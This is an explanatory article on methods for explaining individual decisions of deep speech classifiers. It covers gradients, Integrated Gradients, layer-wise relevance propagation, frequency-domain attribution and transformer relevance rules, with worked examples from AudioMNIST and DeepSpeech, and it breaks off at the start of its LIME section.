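# Explaining Individual Classifications by Deep Speech Networks

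## What explaining one classification of a recording involves

A deep speech network is a neural network with many layers that assigns a recording of speech to one of a set of possible answers. The answers may be words, callers' intents, emotions, speakers' identities, or the labels "genuine" and "fake". The network computes its answer using millions of numbers set during training, so when it mistakes one spoken command for another, nobody can find the reason by reading its code. Methods for explaining individual classifications are meant to recover the reason afterwards, for one recording and one answer. Many of them come from image recognition, where a person can look at the highlighted pixels and see a dog's ear, but people can't recognize speech in a highlighted stretch of sound wave that way.

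### From a sound wave to class scores

*Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a dataset of one-second recordings of people saying single words, such as "stop". It contains 105,829 recordings of 35 words from 2,618 speakers, who mostly used their own phones and laptops. In the standard test, a network chooses among twelve answers: ten commands (including "stop", "go", "up" and "down"), "unknown word" and "silence". Warden's baseline network chose correctly 88.2% of the time.

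The file holds a one-second waveform, a list of 16,000 air-pressure values. Phoneticians would divide the word into four speech sounds, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write as [s], [t], [aa] and [p]. For [s], the speaker forces air through a narrow gap, and the turbulence makes a hiss. For [t], the tongue blocks the air completely and then releases it in a burst. The vocal folds, two small folds of muscle in the larynx, vibrate during the vowel [aa], which is louder and longer. Then the lips close for [p].

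A phoneme is an abstract category of speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Do Computers Understand Human Speech*, uses "phones" for the physical sounds people produce when they intend a phoneme. The phones for a single phoneme vary a good deal. Most Americans pronounce the /t/ in "water" as a quick tap of the tongue, quite unlike the /t/ in "stop", but still count the two as the same sound.

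The fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, about 110 times a second for an average man and 220 for an average woman. Listeners hear it as pitch. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract, the passage above the larynx, and a speaker shifts them by moving the tongue and lips. According to O'Shaughnessy, there is roughly one formant per kilohertz up to 4 kHz, the range that matters most for perception. The lowest two, F1 and F2, largely identify the vowel. In a male voice, they lie near 750 and 940 Hz for the [aa] of "stop" and near 240 and 2,400 Hz for the vowel of "see". A speaker can raise F0 while keeping the formants roughly where they are, so the same vowel can be spoken at a high or low pitch.

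Formants are hard to make out in a waveform and fairly easy to see in a spectrogram, a grid showing the energy of the recording at each time and frequency. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out the usual steps. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the last. A Fourier transform gives the energy E(f, τ) at each frequency f in frame τ. Overlapping triangular filters M_m pool neighbouring frequencies into channels on the Mel scale, which follows human pitch perception, and a logarithm compresses the result:

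S(m, τ) = log Σ_f M_m(f) · E(f, τ)

On this grid the [s] shows up as a cloud of energy at high frequencies, the two closures as gaps, and the vowel as a stack of horizontal bands.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the filter's activation at that position, and the filter's activations at all positions form a feature map. Later layers repeat the operation on the feature maps of earlier ones, so each of their activations depends on a wider stretch of the recording, called its receptive field. The last layer produces a number for each possible answer, called the class score.

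The raw class scores are called logits. To turn them into probabilities, the network takes the exponential of each and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If "stop" has a logit of 6, "up" has 3 and the other ten answers have 0, then "stop" gets a probability of 0.93 and "up" gets 0.05. If a change to the recording lowers the logit of "up" to 0 and leaves all the others the same, the probability of "stop" rises to 0.97 even though its logit is still 6. An explanation of the logit can therefore differ from an explanation of the probability, so it matters which one a method computes.

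Transformers compute class scores differently. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) per time step, and each of its blocks updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, an operation called attention. In *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), seven convolutional blocks turn the raw waveform into one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound, and 12 or 24 transformer blocks then combine these vectors. The model is first trained on unlabelled speech and then given an output layer for a particular task. For instance, in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues attached small classification layers to it and trained the result to identify speakers, their gender, and the intent behind a command. Whisper, the speech recogniser from *Robust Speech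 Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), takes an 80-channel Mel spectrogram as input instead of the waveform. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. One stack of transformer blocks, the encoder, processes the spectrogram, and a second stack, the decoder, writes out text.

The same second of sound thus exists in several forms, and an explanation can attach its scores to any of them.

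| Form of the recording | Values for one second | What one value stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waveform | 16,000 | air pressure at one instant |
| Mel spectrogram (Whisper's settings) | about 98 frames × 80 channels = 7,840 | energy in one frequency band over 25 ms |
| Output of wav2vec 2.0's convolutional blocks | 49 vectors × 512 = 25,088 | one learned feature of 25 ms of sound |

The choice depends only partly on the network. Shen and colleagues obtained spectrogram explanations from wav2vec 2.0, which takes only waveforms. They did this by adding a step before the network that converts a spectrogram back into a waveform.

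A network that sorts commands makes one classification per clip. A speech recogniser makes a long series of them. With its output layer for transcription, wav2vec 2.0 scores the letters of the alphabet afresh at every time step. Whisper's decoder writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the formula for each step:

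p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h, c)

The probabilities for the next token, y_i, depend on the previous tokens, y_<i, the encoded audio, h, and a prompt, c. Every token therefore has its own set of class scores over the whole vocabulary and needs its own explanation. The audio does not always explain the token. Radford and colleagues noticed that early Whisper models tended to output plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many training transcripts named the speaker, even though the 30 seconds of audio the model receives rarely contain the name.

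### Pictures of activations

The most direct way to look inside such a network is to plot its activations. A feature map for the "stop" clip might show a filter's response peaking during the first fifth of a second, where the [s] is. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021), a study of convolutional recognisers, points out that a feature map shows which part of the input a filter responds to, but not what pattern it detects there. A filter that peaks during [s] could be detecting hiss, sudden onsets, or silence at low frequencies. Plotting the filter's weights seldom shows which, because many filters are only three values wide and three high.

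To find the pattern itself, researchers construct an input that excites the unit as strongly as possible. The procedure, activation maximisation, resembles training with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the input changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for input x, the derivative gives the direction in which to change each input value, and η is the size of the step. Starting from noise, a few hundred repetitions usually produce an input to which the unit responds strongly.

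Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, tried this on a network that predicts letters from spectrograms. They chose units that were highly active when the network predicted "a". In the first two layers the optimised inputs were readable, and one first-layer unit responded to energy shifting towards higher frequencies. For a unit in the eighth layer and the output unit for "a", the optimised inputs did not look like spectrograms. Krug and Stober found this unsurprising because English speakers pronounce the letter differently from word to word, and a unit that responds to all the variants has no single typical input.

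Phonemes match sound more closely than letters do, and using them makes the early layers even clearer. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) reports an input optimised for the five second-layer units that respond most to the vowel in "bat". The input had high energy around 700 and 1,900 Hz, where that vowel has its formants. Optimising inputs for deeper layers again produced repetitive patterns unlike natural speech.

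In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the Speech Commands words and optimised 10,000 random starting inputs for each word. The network assigned the result to the intended word 96.8% of the time. A second network, with the same design but trained separately, agreed only 7.6% of the time, so most of these inputs depended on peculiarities of the first network. The researchers then restricted the search to spectrograms that a decoder trained on real speech could generate. Success on the first network fell to 92.1%, and agreement from the second rose to 67.5%. They also turned the inputs into audio and asked listeners to rate its clarity from one ("completely unclear speech") to five. The number of words averaging above 1.5 rose from one of 35 without the decoder to 23 with it, though the speech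 was still hardly intelligible.

The decoder also has a drawback. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* points out that any constraint that pulls the input towards natural speech also hides the unnatural patterns a unit may respond to. The more an optimised input sounds like a word, the harder it is to tell how much of the resemblance comes from the network rather than the constraint.

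Even a complete record of a late layer's activations can fit a sound in which people cannot recognise the word. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it until the activations it produced at one stage of a word-recognition network nearly matched those of a real recording. By construction, the network classified the new sound as the original word. Twenty listeners, choosing among 793 words, were much worse at recognising the word when the matched stage lay deep in the network.

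### Activation and contribution

A plot of activations, however readable, does not show how much each unit contributes to a class score. If the score for "stop" is a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it, a unit with activation 5 and outgoing weight 0 adds 5 × 0 = 0 to the score, while a unit with activation 1 and weight 2 adds 2. The first unit would still be five times as bright in the plot. It might respond to a high F0, which the network has computed but which has no bearing on the score for "stop". If the same unit had a weight of 3 towards "go", it would add 15 to the score for "go", so a unit's contribution depends on which answer is being scored. Contributions can also be negative. An activation of 2 with a weight of −1 adds −2 to the score, but the activation alone does not show that the unit counts against the answer.

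A unit several layers from the output has no single outgoing weight to multiply by. Its activation reaches the score along many paths, through non-linear functions that pass a signal for some inputs and block it for others. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested how well activation indicates importance in an image-recognition network. For 100 images, they switched off highly ranked filters one at a time, recorded how far the score of the top answer dropped, and compared the drops with several measures of importance. Activation had a correlation of 0.07 with the drop. Activation multiplied by the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes) had a correlation of 0.92. Their own measure, conductance, which adds up a unit's influence along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a correlation of 0.79.

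The ranking of the top two deserves little weight, because switching off a single filter is much like measuring a gradient, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. That similarity does not explain the figure for activation as easily. They also found that very few filters decided the answer for any one image, since switching off an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, chosen by conductance, was enough to change it. The exact numbers will not carry over from photographs to speech, but the arithmetic that separates activation from contribution is the same for both.

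### Three questions about one decision

Suppose the network classifies the recording of "stop" as "up". One way to explain this is to identify which parts of the input mattered. An attribution scores how much each part contributed to the class score for "up", and a saliency map displays these scores over the waveform or spectrogram. Here, the scores might be high on the vowel and final closure, which "stop" and "up" roughly share, and near zero on the [s].

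Someone else may want to know what change to the recording would have altered its classification. The explanation is then an edited version that the network classifies differently, such as one with a louder [s] hiss that it classifies as "stop". A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, made to see how the class score changes.

An engineer who has to repair the network will probably ask which filters, layers or attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention within a block) carried the evidence. Audio researchers have studied this question least. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) observes that most methods still explain predictions through spectrogram regions, waveform segments or hand-made features, without showing what the hidden units encode.

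The answers can differ without any of them being wrong. A clip may contain two cues for "stop", either of which is enough for the network to classify it that way. Silencing one cue then leaves the classification unchanged, yet an attribution can correctly give both cues a high score.

All three questions concern a single decision, and an explanation of a single decision is called local. A global explanation describes how the network behaves across many inputs. Activation maximisation is global because it characterises a unit without reference to any one recording. Neuron activation profiles are also global because they average activations over many examples of the same phoneme or letter. Finding that the [s] had no effect on the classification of one clip does not establish that the network ignores [s] in general, since the speaker may have been too far from the microphone in that clip.

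### Judging an explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network used, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper is about text, but the distinction applies widely. A saliency map that highlights a vowel's formants will look right to a phonetician whether or not the network relied on them, and a faithful map may look like scattered dots. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people can base decisions with legal consequences on it.

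Krug and Stober remark that researchers have mostly judged explanation methods for images by how plausible the results look to a person. People can't judge explanations of waveforms this way. It is also hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the network's reasons, because nobody has an independent record of those reasons to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models. It describes how to validate these measures as an open problem.

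Reliability, a more modest requirement, is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when it is produced again under similar conditions. Shen and colleagues take the idea from measurement theory in psychology. They test it by training the same network several times with different random seeds and comparing which parts of a recording rank highest. Reliability alone does not make an explanation good, because a method that always marked the loudest fifth of a second would be perfectly reliable but explain nothing about the network.

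The deletion test is a simple way to check faithfulness. For the "stop" clip, we cut the recording into ten 100-millisecond pieces and rank them by attribution score. We replace the top-ranked piece with a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as silence, and run the network again. Then we replace the second piece as well, and so on down the ranking. If the probability of "stop" falls from 0.93 to 0.40 after one piece and to 0.10 after two, while removing pieces in random order lowers it only to 0.90 and 0.85, the network depends on the top-ranked pieces. Over a whole test set, we can track accuracy instead of probability. The test assumes that silence amounts to "nothing there" for the network, but a word with a gap in it may be unlike anything in the training data.

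## Passing the class score back through the network to the input

A deletion test needs a ranking of the parts of a recording. One way to get it is to silence each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second waveform in turn, which takes one run of the network per sample. Backward methods instead start from a single class score and work back through the layers to the input, scoring every sample in only one to a few hundred passes.

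### The gradient

The gradient of a class score f with respect to the input value x_i is

g_i = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

The attribution here is the derivative of the class score with respect to the input. Activation maximisation uses the same kind of derivative to decide how to change an input. Software computes the derivative with the chain rule, starting with the derivative of the score with respect to the last layer's activations, multiplying by the derivatives of those activations with respect to the layer before, and continuing down to the input. If the logit for "stop" has a gradient of 0.2 at some sample, raising that sample by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.002.

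The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, so it can be zero even for a sound on which the decision depends. Suppose the score for "stop" rises with the strength of the [s] hiss until the strength reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). If the hiss in a recording has a strength of 2, making it slightly louder or softer does not change the score, and the gradient is 0. But removing the hiss would lower the score from 1 to 0. This problem is usually called saturation.

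A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. When the network is a plain weighted sum, this gives each input's exact contribution. It does not help with the hiss, where the product is still 2 × 0 = 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs that lead from a baseline x′ to the recording x:

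IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the hiss example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the difference between the score with the hiss and without it. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance applies the same calculation to units inside the network.

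Integrated Gradients explains the difference between an input's score and a baseline's score, so its attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a score that is the product of two features, x₁ · x₂, both equal to 1. We can think of them as the hiss and the vowel of "stop". From a baseline with neither sound, each receives 1/2. From a baseline that already contains the hiss, the hiss receives 0 and the vowel 1. Both attributions are correct, because the first compares the recording with silence and the second compares it with the hiss alone.

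For a waveform, the obvious baseline is a row of zeros, which is silence. The inputs along the path are then the same word at lower volumes, and a network trained on quiet speakers should handle most of them. Choosing a baseline is harder for a log spectrogram, because a value of zero means an energy of 1 rather than no energy. After normalisation, zero usually represents the average energy.

A silent baseline also hides evidence carried by silence, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is close to zero wherever the recording is nearly silent. Listeners use gaps such as the closure of the [t] in "stop", but this method will give that gap an attribution near zero however much the network relies on it. Gradient times input has the same weakness.

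### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the class score itself. The output unit for the chosen answer starts with a relevance equal to its score, and every other output unit starts with zero. Each unit then passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If input i has activation a_i and reaches unit j through weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = a_i · w_ij, and its relevance is

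R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

For example, a unit with relevance 3 might have two inputs that contribute 4 and −1, which add up to 3. The first input receives 4/3 of the relevance, which is 4, and the second receives −1/3, which is −1, so the total relevance is still 3. The minus sign means that the second input is evidence against the answer.

Now let the second contribution be −3.99. The sum drops to 0.01, and if a large weight further up still gives the unit a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 1,200 and −1,197. Those numbers also add up to 3, but two inputs that almost cancelled each other would now drown out everything else on the map. If the sum were exactly 0, the division would fail. The remedy is to add a small constant ε to the sum z_j = Σ_i z_ij, as Allouche, Asael and colleagues (2025), in *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress in English*, set out:

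R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 0.1, the inputs receive about 109 and −109, and with ε = 1 about 12 and −12. The constant takes the sign of the sum because adding +0.01 to a sum of −0.01 would produce the zero it is meant to prevent. But the constant that stabilizes the result also absorbs relevance. With ε = 0.1, the two inputs together carry 0.27 of relevance instead of 3.

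Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The α1 rule ignores the negative ones, so in the original example the first input receives 3 and the second receives 0. The γ rule enlarges the positive ones. If it doubles the contribution of 4 to 8, the inputs receive 3.43 and −0.43. The scores add up to 3 under each of these rules, so we can't determine which is right by checking that relevance is conserved. Many researchers use a composite, with different rules for early and late layers.

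The choice of rule affects results on speech. Allouche and colleagues trained convolutional networks to tell from a spectrogram whether a two-syllable word is stressed on the first or second syllable, and tested them on words such as "protest", which can be stressed on either. Their best network was right 88% of the time on these words. Under a composite rule, 43% of its relevance fell on the stressed vowel and 28% on the rest of the stressed syllable, compared with 30% and 32% under the basic rule without a constant. Both rules assign more relevance to the stressed syllable than to the unstressed one, but only the composite result supports the stronger claim that the network relies mainly on the vowel. It would also help to know how much of the clip's energy is in the stressed vowel, since a long, loud vowel will receive relevance in any case.

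LRP is also not always distinct from gradient-based methods. Sarpong and Commey report the known result that using the ε rule at every layer gives the same scores as gradient times input if the network has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's sum) and its units turn negative sums into zero. The name "relevance" makes the decomposition sound more definite than it is. LRP divides the score according to rules that people chose, and some of those rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

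### Spoken digits

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) applied LRP to speech in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*. They recorded 60 people saying the digits zero to nine in English, each digit 50 times, in quiet offices with one type of microphone. The dataset, AudioMNIST, contains 30,000 recordings totalling about nine and a half hours. They trained networks for two tasks, recognising the digit and the speaker's gender. Only 12 of the speakers were women, so for the gender task they used those 12 and a random 12 of the 48 men. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data.

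Each task had one network that takes a spectrogram and one that takes the waveform, reduced to 8,000 samples. The spectrogram network was a slightly modified version of AlexNet, an image classifier, and it reached 95.8% accuracy on digits and 95.9% on gender. The waveform network reached 92.5% on digits and 91.7% on gender. Its gender accuracy varied a good deal between test groups because it consistently got one speaker wrong.

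The spectrogram maps depended on the question. For a single recording of a woman saying "zero", relevance fell on different regions when the network was naming the digit and when it was naming the gender. Becker and colleagues could not connect the digit maps to phonemes. The gender maps were easier to read, with most of the relevance at low frequencies. This suggested that the network was using the fundamental frequency and the harmonics just above it. (Harmonics are the multiples of F0 at which a voice also has energy.)

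To test the idea, they scaled the frequency axis of the test spectrograms by a factor of 1.5 for men and 0.66 for women. For the average voices described earlier, this moves a man's F0 from 110 to 165 Hz and a woman's from 220 to 145 Hz, and the spacing of the harmonics changes with it. The network's accuracy fell from about 96% to 20.3%.

The network's accuracy fell below chance, which matters more than the size of the fall. With two possible answers, a network that could get no information from the altered spectrograms would be right about half the time, but this one gave the opposite gender for about 80% of them. Becker and colleagues had changed a property of the voice to the value typical of the other gender, so this is the result we'd expect if the network uses that property as a cue.

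It is less certain which property the network used. Rescaling the frequency axis shifts the formants along with F0, so the first formant of a man's [aa] would move from 750 to 1,125 Hz. Women's formants are on average higher than men's, so a network that relied on formants would also have misclassified the rescaled inputs. The relevance at low frequencies suggests that the network used F0, but the intervention alone can't separate the two. Separating them would require changing the pitch without moving the formants.

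For the waveform networks, Becker and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test in which they set a fraction of the samples to zero, choosing them at random, by loudness, or by relevance. In the digit task, zeroing 1% of the signal left accuracy at 92% for random samples, 85% for the loudest and 77% for the most relevant. In the gender task, random zeroing had no effect until 60% of the signal was gone.

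The zeroing test gives evidence only about where the important samples are. LRP found samples that mattered more to the network than the loudest ones did, by eight percentage points. But each sample contributes to the pitch, the formants, the loudness and every other property of the sound at that instant, so zeroing it damages all of them. Zeroing also adds abrupt jumps to the waveform, which may cause some of the errors. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network follows the waveform's overall outline, which remains when random samples are zeroed but not when the peaks are. They left this idea for later work, and the zeroing test cannot distinguish it from other explanations.

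The waveform maps mostly marked samples of large amplitude, but the basic rule may partly explain this. It makes a sample's relevance proportional to its value, so loud samples tend to receive more relevance whatever the network does.

### From samples to frequencies

Knowing that the 3,000th sample of a recording was relevant is of little use to a person. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) move relevance from samples to frequencies without retraining the network. They add two steps before the network: a Fourier transform, which splits the waveform into sine waves, and the inverse transform, which adds the sine waves back up into exactly the same waveform. The network's input and output stay the same, but there is now a layer in which each unit stands for a frequency, which they call a virtual inspection layer.

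Relevance reaches this layer by the same proportional rule as before. Each sample x_n is a sum of contributions c_kn from sine waves of different frequencies k, so

R_k = Σ_n (c_kn / x_n) · R_n, where c_kn = (r_k / √N) · cos(2πkn/N + φ_k)

Here r_k and φ_k are the amplitude and phase of wave k, and N is the number of samples. If a sample of 0.5 is the sum of 0.4 from a 100 Hz wave and 0.1 from a 300 Hz wave, and its relevance is 2, the first wave receives 1.6 and the second 0.4. Adding a wave's shares over all the samples gives the relevance of its frequency, and the total relevance does not change. Applying the transform to short windows gives relevance over time and frequency, like a spectrogram.

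Vielhaben and colleagues first tested this on a task where they knew which frequencies should matter. They trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies were present in a mixture of sine waves. LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all placed 94% of their positive relevance on the correct frequencies, compared with 51% for the plain gradient. With windows a tenth as long as the signal, the 94% fell to 36%, because a short window can't separate neighbouring frequencies. Using shorter windows to locate when a frequency mattered therefore makes it less clear which frequency it was.

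They then returned to AudioMNIST and compared two networks for recognising the speaker's sex. One took the waveform and the other the strength of each frequency over the whole clip. For men, the waveform network's highest average relevance was at 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz, and for women at 182–255 and 392–487 Hz. These bands fit the fundamental frequency and its first harmonics. The other network concentrated on the fundamental alone, at 83–160 Hz for men and 157–253 Hz for women. It also gave weight to 18–20 Hz in the women's recordings, which is noise. The two sets of relevance scores had an average correlation of only 0.43, so networks can recognise a speaker's sex in different ways even from the same recordings.

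Noise can reveal the class of a speech recording, since recordings of one class often come from one room or one device. Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately added such noise to every "zero" in the training data for a digit network. The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the speaker had said. In the waveform map of one example, the only visible sign of this was some relevance before and after the word. When the relevance was mapped to frequencies instead, it lay between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was. This is the most convincing evidence for the method, because the researchers knew what the network had learned before they looked at the maps.

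They also compared attribution methods on the AudioMNIST digit network using deletion and the reverse procedure, which starts from an empty signal and adds the most relevant parts first. The scores below are areas under the curve of the correct digit's probability.

| Method | Deleting samples (lower is better) | Deleting frequencies (lower is better) | Adding samples (higher is better) | Adding frequencies (higher is better) |
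| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

LRP came first in every column, but the order of the other methods was less stable. When the researchers added samples, the plain gradient did better than Integrated Gradients, so completeness doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that deletion may do different damage in time and in frequency, so the columns are hard to compare.

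*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends the idea to Integrated Gradients, using any transform T that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. The input x becomes z = T(x), the baseline x′ becomes z′ = T(x′), and the gradient of f(T⁻¹(z)) is integrated along a straight line from z′ to z. The attributions still add up to f(x) − f(x′). Because the Fourier transform is linear, the path runs through the same waveforms as in ordinary Integrated Gradients, but the difference in score is divided among frequency components instead of time samples. The baseline can now be the recording with one component filtered out, so the attributions can explain what that component added to the score.

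Kechris and colleagues include the cepstrum in their list of transforms. Speech engineers have long used it to separate the vibration of the vocal folds from the resonances of the vocal tract, so it is a good candidate for investigating the question AudioMNIST left open, whether a network uses pitch or formants. But Kechris and colleagues did not try it on speech, as their case studies were heart rate, epileptic seizures and forecasting.

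### Three methods on one speech recogniser

AudioMNIST networks produce one classification per clip, whereas DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, predicts a character for every frame of a recording. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) applied backward methods to DeepSpeech. The input for each prediction is a block of 19 frames, the current one and nine on either side. Each frame consists of 26 Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the shape of the spectrum, from its broad outline in the lowest coefficients to fine detail in the highest. An attribution for one character is therefore a grid of 19 × 26 scores.

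One study compared the absolute gradient, LRP with the ε rule, and SHAP on 360 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. SHAP replaces random sets of inputs and averages the effect on the score. The absolute gradient was largest for the lowest MFCCs and some of the highest ones. LRP assigned most of the relevance to the lowest ten. SHAP scores were spread evenly over the coefficients but grouped in time, and they differed clearly between frames that held letters and frames that held spaces.

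Much of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. Markert and colleagues note that LRP, unlike the gradient, takes the size of the input into account. In speech, the lowest MFCCs tend to be the largest. For SHAP, the researchers used the median of frames containing letters as the replacement value, and they suspect this choice produced both the even spread and the contrast with spaces.

The gradient and LRP did agree that frames nine to fourteen of the block had more influence than the first eight. Markert and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames, so upcoming frames add more new information.

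They found no method clearly best but preferred LRP because it was fast and detailed. They did not delete the inputs that the methods marked as relevant, randomise the network's weights or compare separately trained copies, so their preference is little evidence that LRP explains the network faithfully.

### Transformers

The basic LRP rule assumes that a unit sums activations multiplied by fixed weights. A transformer's attention step computes its weights from the input, so it multiplies one activation by another, and the rule does not specify how to divide the relevance between them. AttnLRP, a 2024 set of rules for transformers, assigns half to the attention weights and half to the vectors they mix. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules for information about each token's position, which also enters the computation and should receive a share of the relevance.

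Until recently, researchers had to write such rules into a modified copy of each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines them for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which nearly all networks are built. However, software for computing gradients stores only the values that gradients need. For a sum a + b, it stores neither number because both derivatives are always 1, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. Lee and Millan Arias's program, DynamicLRP, postpones this division, continues towards the input until it can recover the missing values, and then fills in the relevance.

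DynamicLRP covers all 2,729 operations in a small version of Whisper and 2,021 of the 2,022 in a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, so it can produce relevance scores for both. It is not yet known whether those scores are faithful, because Lee and Millan Arias ran their faithfulness tests on text and images. On an image transformer, they measured the area under the curve when the least relevant parts were deleted first and subtracted the area when the most relevant parts were deleted first, so a higher score is better. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, Integrated Gradients scored 0.10, and gradient times input scored about zero, no better than a random order. If speech transformers behave the same way, the gradient methods that work tolerably on small convolutional networks will be a poor choice for them.

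For fake-speech detectors built on wav2vec 2.0, *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) combines gradients with the model's attention maps to score each time step of the raw waveform.

The largest speech transformers that anyone has applied LRP to are language models that accept sound. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) applied AttnLRP to three of them. In these models, an audio encoder turns the recording into a series of audio tokens, which the language model processes together with the written question. Allouche and Keshet asked one model, Qwen2-Audio, whether a certain sound was present in each of 100 clips, all of which contained it. The audio tokens received 34% of the relevance, and the text received the rest. Of the audio's share, 31% fell within the stretch where the sound occurred.

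They then adjusted the model's internal vectors as it answered, to shift relevance towards the audio tokens. The audio's share of relevance rose to 42%, and the portion of that share in the correct stretch of audio rose to as much as 57%, although the procedure had no information about where the sound was. On a separate set of questions about speech, the model's accuracy rose from 57.6% to 66.1%. This improvement suggests that the relevance scores track something the model uses, but the evidence is indirect because the adjusted model is not quite the one whose decisions needed explaining.

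The meaning of the 31% is also limited because Allouche and Keshet pass relevance back through the language model only as far as the audio tokens, not through the encoder to the sound. The encoder is a version of Whisper's, and its attention blocks mix information from the whole clip into every token. A token at the two-second mark can therefore carry evidence from the fifth second, so a high score for that token does not show that the evidence occurred at two seconds.

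## Masking stretches of speech and altering the voice

We can change the sound, rerun the whole network, including the encoder, and see how the class score changes, instead of tracing the score backwards. This works on any network, including a commercial one that returns scores but has secret weights. The results depend on how long a stretch we mask and what we put in its place.

### Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

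The simplest method, leave-one-out, silences one segment of the recording at a time. The score of segment i for an answer is the drop in that answer's probability:

r_i = f(x) − f(x without segment i)

A five-word command takes six runs.

Leave-one-out fails when the evidence is redundant. Suppose someone tells a voice assistant, "Louder, turn it up", and the network gives the action "increase" a probability of 0.9 if the audio contains either "louder" or "up" and 0.1 if it contains neither. Silencing "louder" leaves "up" audible, so "louder" scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. "Up" also scores 0, although the two words together raise the probability by 0.8. If a probability of 0.9 required both words, silencing either would lower it to 0.1. Each word would then score 0.8, and the total of 1.6 would be twice the real change.

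LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, silences several segments at once. It makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the recording, each with a random set of segments silenced, and describes each copy by a mask z, in which z_i is 1 if segment i is audible and 0 if it is silent. It then fits a weighted sum to the network's scores:

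g(z) = w_0 + w_1·z_1 + … + w_d·z_d

The fit minimises Σ_m π_m · (f(x_m) − g(z_m))², where x_m is the m-th copy and π_m is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights w_1 to w_d are the segments' scores.

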